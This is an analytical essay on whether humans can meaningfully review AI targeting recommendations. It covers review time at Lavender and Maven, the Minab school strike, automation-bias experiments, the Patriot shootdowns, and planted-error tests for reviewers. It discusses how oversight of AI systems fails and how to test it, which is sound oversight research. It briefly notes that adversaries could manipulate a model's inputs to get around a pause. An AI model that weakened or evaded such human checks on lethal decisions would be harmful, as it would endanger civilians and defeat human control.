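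In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli discusses the veto case, in which a system acts by default while a person is nominally on the loop. Oktenli argues that any action the system finishes before that person can intervene "was, in practice, taken without authority", and that the commander answers for a decision he or she never made. Oktenli wants the system to pause for a fixed time before any high-stakes action and to abort if authorisation does not arrive. A mechanism outside the AI model should enforce the pause, so that an enemy who manipulates the model's inputs cannot bypass it. Low-stakes actions, such as moving or collecting more sensor data, could go ahead without a person's approval.

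Oktenli also writes that the answer is not to slow autonomy down to human speed. For lethal strikes, however, the proposal does roughly that, since the weapon cannot fire until a person authorises it. The delay matters little if the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, but a ship's crew could die if missiles are approaching. An enemy could also jam the radio link to make weapons abort. A veto is easier to justify for missile defence, though even there a rushed judgement can be disastrous. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

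A rule requiring an officer's consent can work like a veto rule in practice. If the officer can approve 50 targets with one click, a bad target goes ahead unless the officer notices and removes it. An inspector can test how approval works in an exercise by leaving a recommendation unanswered to see whether the system proceeds, and then trying to approve a whole list at once.

Software agents make it harder to decide what *n* should count. Oktenli warns that individual steps can look harmless ("move here, scan that") but add up to an attack, and that an agent may take hundreds of them a minute. No one could review every step at that rate, so it makes more sense to count each proposed attack as one recommendation and show the reviewer the steps that led to it. Reading those steps makes each check take longer.

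### When more reviewers do not help

Suppose a drone finds a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes. A sound check takes 15 minutes, and passing the answer to the weapon takes another minute. Even with a hundred idle reviewers, none could finish in time if each worked alone. The latency test requires that the wait in the queue, the check and the time to pass on the answer together fit within the time available.

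The unit can sometimes split the check among several people. If one confirms that the vehicle is a launcher, another looks for civilians and a third considers the law, each might need five minutes, and the answer would reach the weapon after six. The check still takes 15 minutes of reviewers' time in total, so splitting it solves the latency problem but doesn't improve throughput.

*Governing Acceleration*, a student essay in the Oxford Political Review, recommends structured delays for particularly high-risk decisions. A delay gives reviewers more time before an attack, but if 400 recommendations keep arriving every hour, ten reviewers still have only 1.5 minutes for each.

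If the reviewer cannot finish the check in time, the consequences depend on why time runs out. If a launcher drives away, the force misses a target, which may matter a great deal if the launcher later fires. But the force may kill people it had no right to attack if a weapon attacks before the reviewer has finished.

### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known allegation about review time concerns Lavender, an Israeli database that scores people by their apparent links to armed groups (a companion system called Gospel, or Habsora, recommends buildings). The allegation comes from an investigation by Yuval Abraham, published in the Israeli magazine +972 in April 2024, that relied on unnamed intelligence officers. According to the passage in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence. One source described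 spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person was male. TRT World quotes an officer who did "dozens of them every day" and felt they had "zero added-value as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval.

The Israeli military rejected much of this account in a statement to the *Guardian*, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It added that directives require analysts to examine targets independently, and that procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and collateral damage for each target. The statement gives no review times, and Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, notes that the military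 did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure.

Both accounts could be accurate, since the military described its rules and the officers described their practice. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says a full assessment is impossible without access to the systems, but finds that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. The 20 seconds may also have been only one stage of review. Elliott cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say lawyers and senior intelligence officers later examine the recommendations in a "target room". According to Mimran, they sometimes send targets back.

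Judging by the officer's own numbers, workload was probably not the main cause. At 20 seconds each, 60 targets take 20 minutes, while an eight-hour shift would allow eight minutes for each. Unless other duties filled the rest of the day, the officer had time for a longer check, and according to the sources, the army did not require one. Meaningful review would still be structurally improbable, because the army planned it that way, but hiring more reviewers would not fix the problem.

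Some Israeli officers also described sampling. According to Ynetnews, an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's output and found it 90 percent accurate, and the army then approved extensive use. Fortune reports that Lavender's list held as many as 37,000 people at one point. If 10 percent of the whole list was wrong, as in the sample, about 3,700 people did not belong on it, and the sample could not show which ones. Checking all 37,000 for 15 minutes each would take 9,250 hours, or about 23 eight-hour shifts for 50 analysts. These checks would cover only identity. Shortly before a strike, officers would still have to establish where the person was and who was nearby.

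Elliott makes a separate calculation from official figures. According to Israeli announcements, the air force struck 800 targets in the first 20 hours of its 2023 campaign and 3,600 in the first 100, an average of 36 an hour over the 100 hours. Mimran estimates that at most 50 lawyers were on rotating duty, and Elliott guesses from this that about ten were reviewing targets at any time. Elliott considers diligent review at that pace implausible. Ten lawyers reviewing 36 targets an hour, however, would have nearly 17 minutes for each target. That may be too short for a crowded building, but it is 50 times as long as 20 seconds, so Elliott's calculation does not corroborate the officers' claim.

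The true figure could be higher or lower. The strike count leaves out files that the lawyers read and rejected, but the military had already validated some targets before the war. Elliott's figures also do not show how many of the 3,600 targets came from Lavender or Gospel.

Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments that not every target file needs a lawyer, and that only deliberate strikes, which staff plan in advance, require a formal estimate of collateral damage. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops on the ground in Gaza on 8 October, when the air campaign began, so few of the targets were probably urgent enough for the faster procedure. Cox is right that a shortage of lawyers does not prove that nobody reviewed the targets. But Elliott has the better argument about whether there was time for review, because staff can take longer to check most buildings unless someone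 is launching rockets from them.

There is less evidence about Gospel. The Conversation cites a Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence officer said that human review of every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all". +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* says that the army's AI systems generate more targets in a day than people could produce in a year. If the same number of people had to review every target, they would have less than 1/365 as much time for each one as before. But neither article establishes how many reviewers there were or how many recommendations reached them.

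### Target numbers in the 2026 Iran war

The United States has published more about how many targets it struck in Iran than about how anyone reviewed them. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Al-Monitor (2026) reports a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. An opinion piece in Rudaw relays a *Washington Post* report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day with language models, up from fewer than 100 before AI.

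The table gives these figures as hourly averages and shows how many reviewers would have to be on duty at all times to spend 15 minutes on each target.

| Figure | Kind of evidence | Average per hour | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel in Gaza, 3,600 targets in 100 hours | Military announcement | 36 | 9 |
| US in Iran, 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | Published reports | 42 | 11 |
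| US in Iran, 13,000 targets in 38 days | White House count | 14 | 4 |
| US in Iran, 300 to 500 targets a day | Think tank estimate | 13 to 21 | 4 to 6 |
| Maven, 5,000 targets a day | Press report, second-hand | 208 | 53 |

Keeping 11 reviewers on duty would take about 33 people in three shifts. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's combatant commands. The first day's pace was therefore compatible with 15-minute checks. But if a sound check took two hours, the first day would have required 84 reviewers on duty.

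Reviewers may have sorted through many more recommended targets than the force struck, in which case the Maven figure is more relevant. But "processing" a target could mean anything from putting it on a list to preparing it for approval. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's performance in the war.

Statements about review time in Iran are vague. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the windows for reviewing intelligence are "exceedingly small", but O'Connor's article contains no figure in minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, said that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Cooper was describing processes in general, not how long an officer takes to approve a strike, so critics should not quote his "seconds"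 as a review time.

The official should run the throughput test for each kind of reviewer, because a unit may have plenty of analysts but too few specialists. ProPublica reported that Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, had cut its ten-person team for reducing civilian harm to one person before refilling "a handful" of posts. At the first day's rate, the original ten working in two shifts could have spent about seven minutes on each target, while one person working all 24 hours would have had 86 seconds.

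These cuts may have mattered at Minab, where a US missile hit the girls' primary school on the first day. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that relied on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven recommended it for attack. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, and some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people instead of AI. These accounts are compatible if Maven passed on an old mistake that staff had failed to correct.

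Lack of time explains only part of this. The building was stationary and had been on file for years. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that staff ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". If so, Minab is better evidence that staff chose to skip a check than that they had too little time for one.

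### Can software free time for scrutiny?

Supporters of targeting software argue that it gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in an interview cited by CSIS that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and about 3 percent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, they could spend up to 33 times as long on analysis. A large improvement is plausible, since staff using older systems consulted printouts from terminals in different places.

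The gain depends on keeping the same number of staff and not adding targets. CSIS's main example of Maven's productivity is an Army corps that, in exercises, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Three percent of 2,000 people's time equals the full-time work of 60 people, three times what 20 can provide. Cukor's percentages are rough and did not describe that cell, and software can also speed up the analysis itself. Still, the comparison suggests that the corps used the time saved mainly to reduce staff.

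A claim by Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, leads to a similar conclusion. In Rudaw's account, Sankar said that preparing a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and that one person did the equivalent in about two weeks in 2026. At 160 working hours a month, the older method took at least 48 hours of analyst time per target. One person working 12 hours a day for two weeks has about ten minutes per target, which is well below even 3 percent of 48 hours, or nearly an hour and a half. Sankar had reason to make the saving sound large because he was promoting a product, but he was claiming that the work needs less human time, not that people scrutinise targets for longer.

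Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that identifying targets precisely is meaningless if volume, speed and institutional incentives leave no time to catch errors. "Meaningless" is too strong, because a more accurate program makes fewer errors even if nobody checks its output. Their evidence from Minab is also weak. They treat it as increasingly certain that Claude identified the school, but Bloomberg's sources pointed to an outdated record. They are right, though, that a headquarters can use the time it saves to attack more targets instead of checking each one more carefully.

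The evidence about results so far does little to strengthen the supporters' case. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after the AI was introduced, with no evidence that it had reduced harm. The increase does not prove that the AI caused the harm, because other things may have changed at the same time.

Software can also do some of the checking. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after Minab. Maven now reassesses the underlying intelligence, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. The flags should shorten the search for contrary evidence, but someone has to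 resolve each one, and Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. If CNN's sources are right, staff ignored warnings before the school strike, so more warnings will help only if officers must respond to them before approving a strike.

### When a short final check is enough

Ninety seconds can be enough for a final check if all it has to do is confirm that nothing has changed. An analyst may have studied a radar site for days, and the officer on duty then needs only to look at a new image and the analyst's conclusion. Before accepting this explanation, an official should confirm that:

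- a person examined this particular target and the evidence for it, not just the type of target;
- the examination was recent enough, given how quickly the site could change;
- the final reviewer can see who did it, when, and what has changed since;
- the final reviewer can stop the attack and send the file back.

The Minab case appears to fail the second condition. The New York Times reports that intelligence officers are supposed to use imagery or other data to update and verify older targets. But the school was still on record as a military site.

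Earlier checks also need reviewers. A force can build up a stock of verified targets in peacetime and attack them quickly when a war begins, which may explain much of the first day in Iran. The stock then runs down. O'Connor cites Axios reporting that, by July, Cooper had told officials in Washington that the list of designated targets "had been mostly exhausted". Staff who find new targets during a war have to do both the early and final checks at wartime pace, so the throughput test should count the time for both.

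### Records that would settle the question

Most of the disagreements about review time could be resolved with a few records for each period of fighting:

- the number of recommendations at each stage in the busiest hour, including those that reviewers rejected;
- the number of reviewers on duty, by specialty;
- how long each file was open and which evidence the reviewer looked at;
- the date of the last earlier check and who carried it out;
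- the time between the recommendation and the strike, and what the system did when nobody answered;
- how many recommendations reviewers refused, and how many approved targets later proved to be wrong.

Lavender's critics would be right if files were open for 20 seconds and nobody had examined the targets before, but the Israeli military's account would be much more convincing if those 20 seconds followed an independent examination the previous day. Refusal rates are harder to interpret, because a low rate could mean either that the recommendations were good or that reviewers approved them carelessly. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody "checks the answer afterwards". Comparing approvals with what the strikes hit would help distinguish good recommendations from careless approval.

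Little of this is public. In July the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) published a letter asking the Pentagon to explain by 14 August how analysts report concerns about targets, how staff then review those targets, and why the Minab school stayed on the list for years. These questions are about procedures, so even full answers might not reveal how many people reviewed the first day's targets or how long they had for each. In late November the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation, according to O'Connor.

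## Testing whether the reviewer can detect an error

A reviewer with half an hour for each target can still approve every wrong recommendation if the screen looks the same whether the program is right or wrong. Once an official knows how much time reviewers have, the next step is to find out what they can see, how often they notice mistakes, and whether noticing one stops the attack.

### Three sources of opacity

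Suppose a program labels a truck as a rocket launcher with a score of 87, and an officer must approve the strike. An error may be hard to detect because a neural network calculates the score from a huge number of numerical weights. Even its developers may be unable to explain why this truck scored 87 and a similar one scored 40. The review could still be meaningful if the officer also has clear video of the truck, because he or she can look for launch tubes without knowing anything about the model.

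Another obstacle is input data that the officer cannot see. Part of the score may come from an intercepted phone call that only another agency's staff are allowed to hear. Even if the model were a simple, fully documented formula, the officer could not tell whether a translator had misunderstood the call. The officer needs access to the recording, or a colleague with clearance who checks it and signs for the result.

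Review can also fail when the officer's only evidence is the program's own output: the label, the score, a box around a blurred shape and perhaps a paragraph describing the target. With more time, the officer can only reread the same claim. Another sensor, or an analyst who examined the site without seeing the label, would give the officer something to check the output against.

A system can have all three faults, but an official should record each one separately. A ministry that hears only that its software is a "black box" may buy an explanation tool when its reviewers need a security clearance or a second camera.

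### The chance of stopping an error

For a review to stop a wrong recommendation, the reviewer must examine the evidence for it and not just its label, detect the error, and stop the action. Let *e* be the chance that the reviewer examines the evidence, *d* the chance of detecting the error after examining the evidence, and *o* the chance of stopping the action after detecting the error. The chance that the review stops a wrong recommendation is then *e* × *d* × *o*.

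Suppose 100 of a program's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If *e* is 0.5, reviewers examine 50 of the wrong ones. If *d* is 0.4, they detect 20 errors, and if *o* is 0.8, they stop 16. The other 84 pass. These values are only illustrative, but for any values, the share of errors stopped can't exceed the lowest of the three. With *d* at 0.4, reviewers who examine everything and always act on what they find would still stop only 40 errors. Even if all three values were 0.9, about 27 errors would pass.

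Raising one value can lower another. If a commander orders the same staff to examine every case, *e* rises to 1, but each check gets half the time. If *d* then falls to 0.2, the reviewers still stop only 16 errors. Adding a second reviewer who independently stops 16 percent of the remaining 84 errors would stop about 13 more, but the second reviewer may stop none if both rely on the same misleading label.

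All three chances apply only to wrong recommendations, so a log showing that officers opened half of all files does not establish that *e* is 0.5. They may have opened the files that looked odd or were quickest to read.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Experiments usually show the participant every case, so they provide little evidence about *e*. They mostly measure *d* and *o* together, by testing whether a person looking at a case resists wrong advice.

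Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. In most rounds, an adviser presented as either an AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation that was right or wrong at random, and the participant could switch answers. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after AI advice an estimated 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with somewhat more and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

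These percentages measure reliance, not error, because a switch to correct advice counts the same as a switch to wrong advice. The participants also had good reason to accept advice, since in practice rounds without time pressure they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked at wrong advice separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3 percent of cases and the civilians in 18.2 percent.

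The cadets were much better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent for the other group. The gap in switching rates remains after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but the study cannot show that military training caused it. Both switching rates probably understate the risk for someone who starts with the right answer, because they appear to include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and so could not switch to it.

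People did far worse in a task that gave them nothing to check the AI's advice against. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed civilian participants a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol, hear a robot's opinion and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random. In the first experiment, with 135 people, when the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3 percent of the time and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. In the second, with 423 people, they changed it 67.3 percent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent.

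Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate real military procedure, and their participants had no military expertise. But the participants were in much the same position as an officer whose only evidence is the program's output, because they had only a fading memory to check the robot's opinion against. This may partly explain why the results differ from those of the aircraft study, although the two studies also measured different things.

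Laboratory results may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when specialists did a task from their own work than when online workers, who tend to hurry, judged matters they knew nothing about. An officer approving a strike has far more reason to be careful than an online worker, but may also feel rushed by a commander waiting for an answer.

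### When people trust the machine too little

Some reviewers make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Black Box Warfare*, a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a replica of a real targeting program. According to its abstract, as reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when expected collateral damage was high. This evidence is valuable because the participants and the interface were both realistic, but it can't establish what Israeli officers did in Gaza, where procedures and pressure from above may have mattered more than personal trust.

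Kahn and colleagues also report more aversion than automation bias. They count cadets and civilians as rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easier AI rounds. That figure seems too high, because only about half of the advice was correct, so participants would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The number of rounds in the calculation suggests that the paper also counts as aversion rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI and so did not switch.

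A reviewer who distrusts the software can stop errors without detecting them. In the illustration, a reviewer who rejected half of all recommendations at random would stop about 50 of the 100 wrong ones, three times as many as the reviewers who stopped 16, but would also block 450 correct ones. Distrust is more dangerous when the software warns against an attack, for example because a building is a school.

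The 1988 *Vincennes* shootdown shows how hard it can be to tell distrust from confusion. Kahn and colleagues treat it as algorithm aversion, since the crew rejected the Aegis combat system's correct identification of a civilian aircraft. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on the display. Aegis had accurate data showing that the aircraft was climbing, but no indicator of how fast its altitude was changing, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on scratch pads during combat. An engineer had pressed for such an indicator in the 1970s, without success. Aegis may also have reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing, without alerting anyone. On Ding's account, the crew misread the machine more than they distrusted it, so telling them to trust computers would not have helped.

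### What explanations change

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes two ways to reduce over-reliance. Designers can encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves, or they can help people understand the system by explaining its outputs or showing how certain it is. Explaining an opaque model's outputs has had mixed results in experiments.

In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced aversion and led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. More thoughtful evaluation is an improvement, but reduced aversion helps only if the recommendations deserve more trust.

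*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result with software that detects cyberattacks on drone networks. In the study, 57 people with some experience of AI judged the same 20 alerts, chosen so that the software was wrong on six. One group saw only the software's verdict, another also had a dashboard of charts explaining it, and a third could question a chatbot that drew on the same explanations.

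| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct decisions overall | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations raised people's overall accuracy to about 70 percent, which is what they would have scored by accepting every verdict, since the software was right on 14 of the 20 alerts. Accuracy rose largely because people agreed with the software more often, and they became worse at catching its mistakes. The groups had only 19 people each and nobody was defending a real network, so the exact percentages may not carry over to targeting. Still, an official should not accept a rise in overall accuracy as proof that explanations improve review.

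One possible reason is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence without judging its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment that found this. People in the experiment also handled wrong predictions best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. An explanation also comes from the same system that is under review. It can show that the model relied on something irrelevant, such as the truck's shadow, but it cannot show that the image is two years old unless someone has recorded the date.

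Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only when they ask for it. A targeting unit could have the officer describe the truck from the video before the label appears. This takes time, and the officer will still guess that the program flagged the truck for a reason. But it creates a record of what the officer saw unaided, which an inspector can later compare with the final decision.

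### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A system can be opaque without using modern AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft while relying on software that followed programmed rules.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. An electronic query to the aircraft's identification transponder brought no reply, because the transponder had a fault that the pilot and navigator did not know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

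Querying the aircraft's transponder gave the crew little protection because the Patriot computer already used a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The lack of a reply was therefore not an independent check on the computer's classification. The inquiry found that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

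The inquiry also criticised the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which covered many types from around the world instead of the known Iraqi threat. Crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had little training in spotting false alarms. US Central Command concluded that this crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If both inquiries are right, another crew with the same training and equipment would probably have shot down the Tornado too.

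After this incident, commanders added a human step. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who later studied the shootdowns for the service, describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Batteries kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone had taken a second look. In early April, radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. Because there was no missile, the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed its pilot.

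A military investigation attributed the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries, according to a *Washington Post* report in the AI Incident Database. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the directing officer, who in its view had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and thinks the board judged with hindsight. Ding adds that Patriot radars working close together could create such "ghost tracks" when following the same aircraft. If interference between the two batteries' radars produced the track, their agreement does little to confirm it.

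Findings by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, support Hawley's view that the fault lay mainly with the organisation. The Board found that the identification system had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, that nobody had fixed it, and that designers had built Patriot's largely automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles amid 41,000 friendly flights. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been false.

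The board nevertheless called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because crews engaged all nine missiles and none caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. A crew that doubted every alarm might have let a missile through. The board recommended more operator control, and Hawley reports that the Army now teaches trainees to question the system's classifications. He remains pessimistic because people are bad at staying alert for hours and then judging a rare emergency within a minute.

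More recently, the cruiser *Gettysburg* had similar trouble when it fired on American F/A-18s and shot one down during the carrier *Harry S. Truman*'s Middle East deployment. The US Navy released its findings in December 2025, as reported in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). By one account of the investigation, Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. A radar plane that could have provided independent confirmation had radar problems at the same time.

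### Evidence and error rates

To test whether the reviewer has independent evidence, an official can take a sample of recommendations, list everything the reviewer sees, and mark each item that the program produced or used. Original video is better than a label, even if the program used the same video, because the reviewer can interpret it differently. But the reviewer needs evidence from a separate source to detect a mistake in the source itself, such as footage of the wrong street or the outdated record of the Minab school.

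Reviewers should also know how often the program is wrong for each type of target in conditions like theirs. A success rate measured on real missiles would not have shown a Patriot crew how the software treated a Tornado with a broken transponder. The error rate should come from comparing past recommendations with what was actually there, and the official should ask who did the comparison.

General assurances about a system are a poor substitute for testing whether the reviewer can detect its errors. Kahn and colleagues told some participants that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and others that testing was still under way. The cadets switched answers nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The advice was right or wrong at random whatever the description, so the cadets were responding to a claim unrelated to its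 accuracy, though the paper presents their response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Confident claims in a supplier's brochure could have the same effect in a real headquarters.

### Tests with planted errors

The most direct test is to plant wrong recommendations in an exercise. The official can then measure *e* from the files reviewers opened and the evidence they viewed, *d* from the errors they reported, and *o* from the reported errors they stopped. If trained crews with normal staffing let most of the planted errors through, the problem lies in how the force designed or organised the review. No armed force seems to have published such results for targeting software in service.

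Reviewers must not be able to tell when they are being tested. Ding describes trials of Aegis in which threats could come only from a predictable area, and crews could tell a test was about to begin when aircraft left the range. Planted errors should resemble real ones (an old image, a mistranslated call, a bus labelled as a troop carrier) and be about as rare. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, 30 percent of the alerts were wrong, which would keep most people suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A unit that does well in a test full of errors could therefore still do badly with software that is wrong once in 200 cases.

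A test needs many planted errors to show that reviewers rarely miss them. If reviewers catch all 20 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show that they miss fewer than 1 percent, they would have to catch about 300 in a row. An official can combine results from many exercises if the software, staffing and procedures have not changed much between them.

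Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* warns of leaders who fail to act because the system made no recommendation. A program might also recommend a legitimate target without flagging the clinic next door. The West Point experiment could not test for omissions because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

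### Why a low override rate proves nothing

A low override rate can result from either good recommendations or careless approval. For example, three very different units could all report that their officers refuse 2 percent of recommendations.

| Unit, per 1,000 recommendations | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones refused | Correct ones refused | Override rate | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
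| Accurate program, excellent reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Weaker program, reviewers from the earlier illustration | 100 | 16 | 4 | 2% | 84 |
| Weaker program, reviewers who refuse at random | 100 | 2 | 18 | 2% | 98 |

The override rate is *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*, where *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *s* is the chance of stopping an error (*e* × *d* × *o*), and *f* is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers refuse. Readers cannot work out *p*, *s* and *f* from a published override rate alone. A high rate is also ambiguous, since it could come from alert reviewers, a bad program or general distrust.

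The override rate becomes useful when combined with other measurements. Planted errors give an estimate of *s*, and later checks of approved targets show how many errors got through. In the weaker program's first unit, such checks would find that 84 of 980 approved targets, or nearly 9 percent, were wrong, which would rule out the flattering explanation that few overrides mean few errors. If overrides fall by half after a software update, either the program has improved or the reviewers have become less careful, and a new round of planted errors can help show which.

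### Freedom to refuse

An official can check whether one reviewer's objection is enough to halt an attack, who can overrule it, and whether refusing takes more paperwork than approving. Personnel records may show whether reviewers who often refused received worse assessments. Interviews matter too, because an officer who expects trouble for refusing may approve a doubtful target without recording the doubt.

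The controls themselves need testing. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" believed the system would still wait before firing. In an exercise, reviewers should try to stop an attack at each stage, including after launch if the weapon allows it, while someone confirms that it stops. At least one planted error should concern a target that a senior commander is openly impatient to hit, because a reviewer who would reject an attack on an anonymous truck may still approve one the commander wants.

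## Classifying four systems step by step

After testing target selection, review time and error detection separately, an official has to combine the results into one classification. Dividing systems into autonomous weapons and everything else is too coarse. Conn et al. (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, point out that decision-support software may not qualify as an autonomous weapon because people are still in charge, yet its use may significantly increase civilian deaths. The procedure below therefore classifies systems as autonomous, autonomy-enabling or reviewable decision support.

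The procedure combines the earlier tests. It is not law, and no government has adopted it. Binding rules of any kind may be a long way off. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement governments reached in November left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

### Six questions

1. Who selects the target? The official finds the last point at which a person chose a particular object or a specific group. As in the official selection tests, choosing an area or a type of target does not count.
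2. Does the output lead to force? If nobody attacks anything because of it, the procedure ends here. If the system selects a target and attacks it without needing a person's approval, it is autonomous. If a person has to approve, the official goes on.
3. Is there enough time? The planned number of recommendations has to fit within the reviewers' hours, and each check has to finish before the attack.
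4. Can reviewers detect an error and stop the attack? The official looks at the evidence they see, their authority to refuse, and how many planted errors they stop in exercises.
5. What happens if nobody acts? If the attack goes ahead, the person has only a veto. The system is then autonomous, unless a person had already chosen that particular target.
6. Does the plan itself cause any failure? If reviewers lack time or cannot detect errors because of the design, the roster, the tempo or restricted access to evidence, the system is autonomy-enabling. A careless officer or a broken screen does not put it in that class.

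A system that gets through all six questions without a planned failure is reviewable decision support. An accidental failure does not change the class, but the force has to fix the fault. For an autonomous system, the third, fourth and fifth questions are still worth answering because they show whether a supervisor could stop a bad attack.

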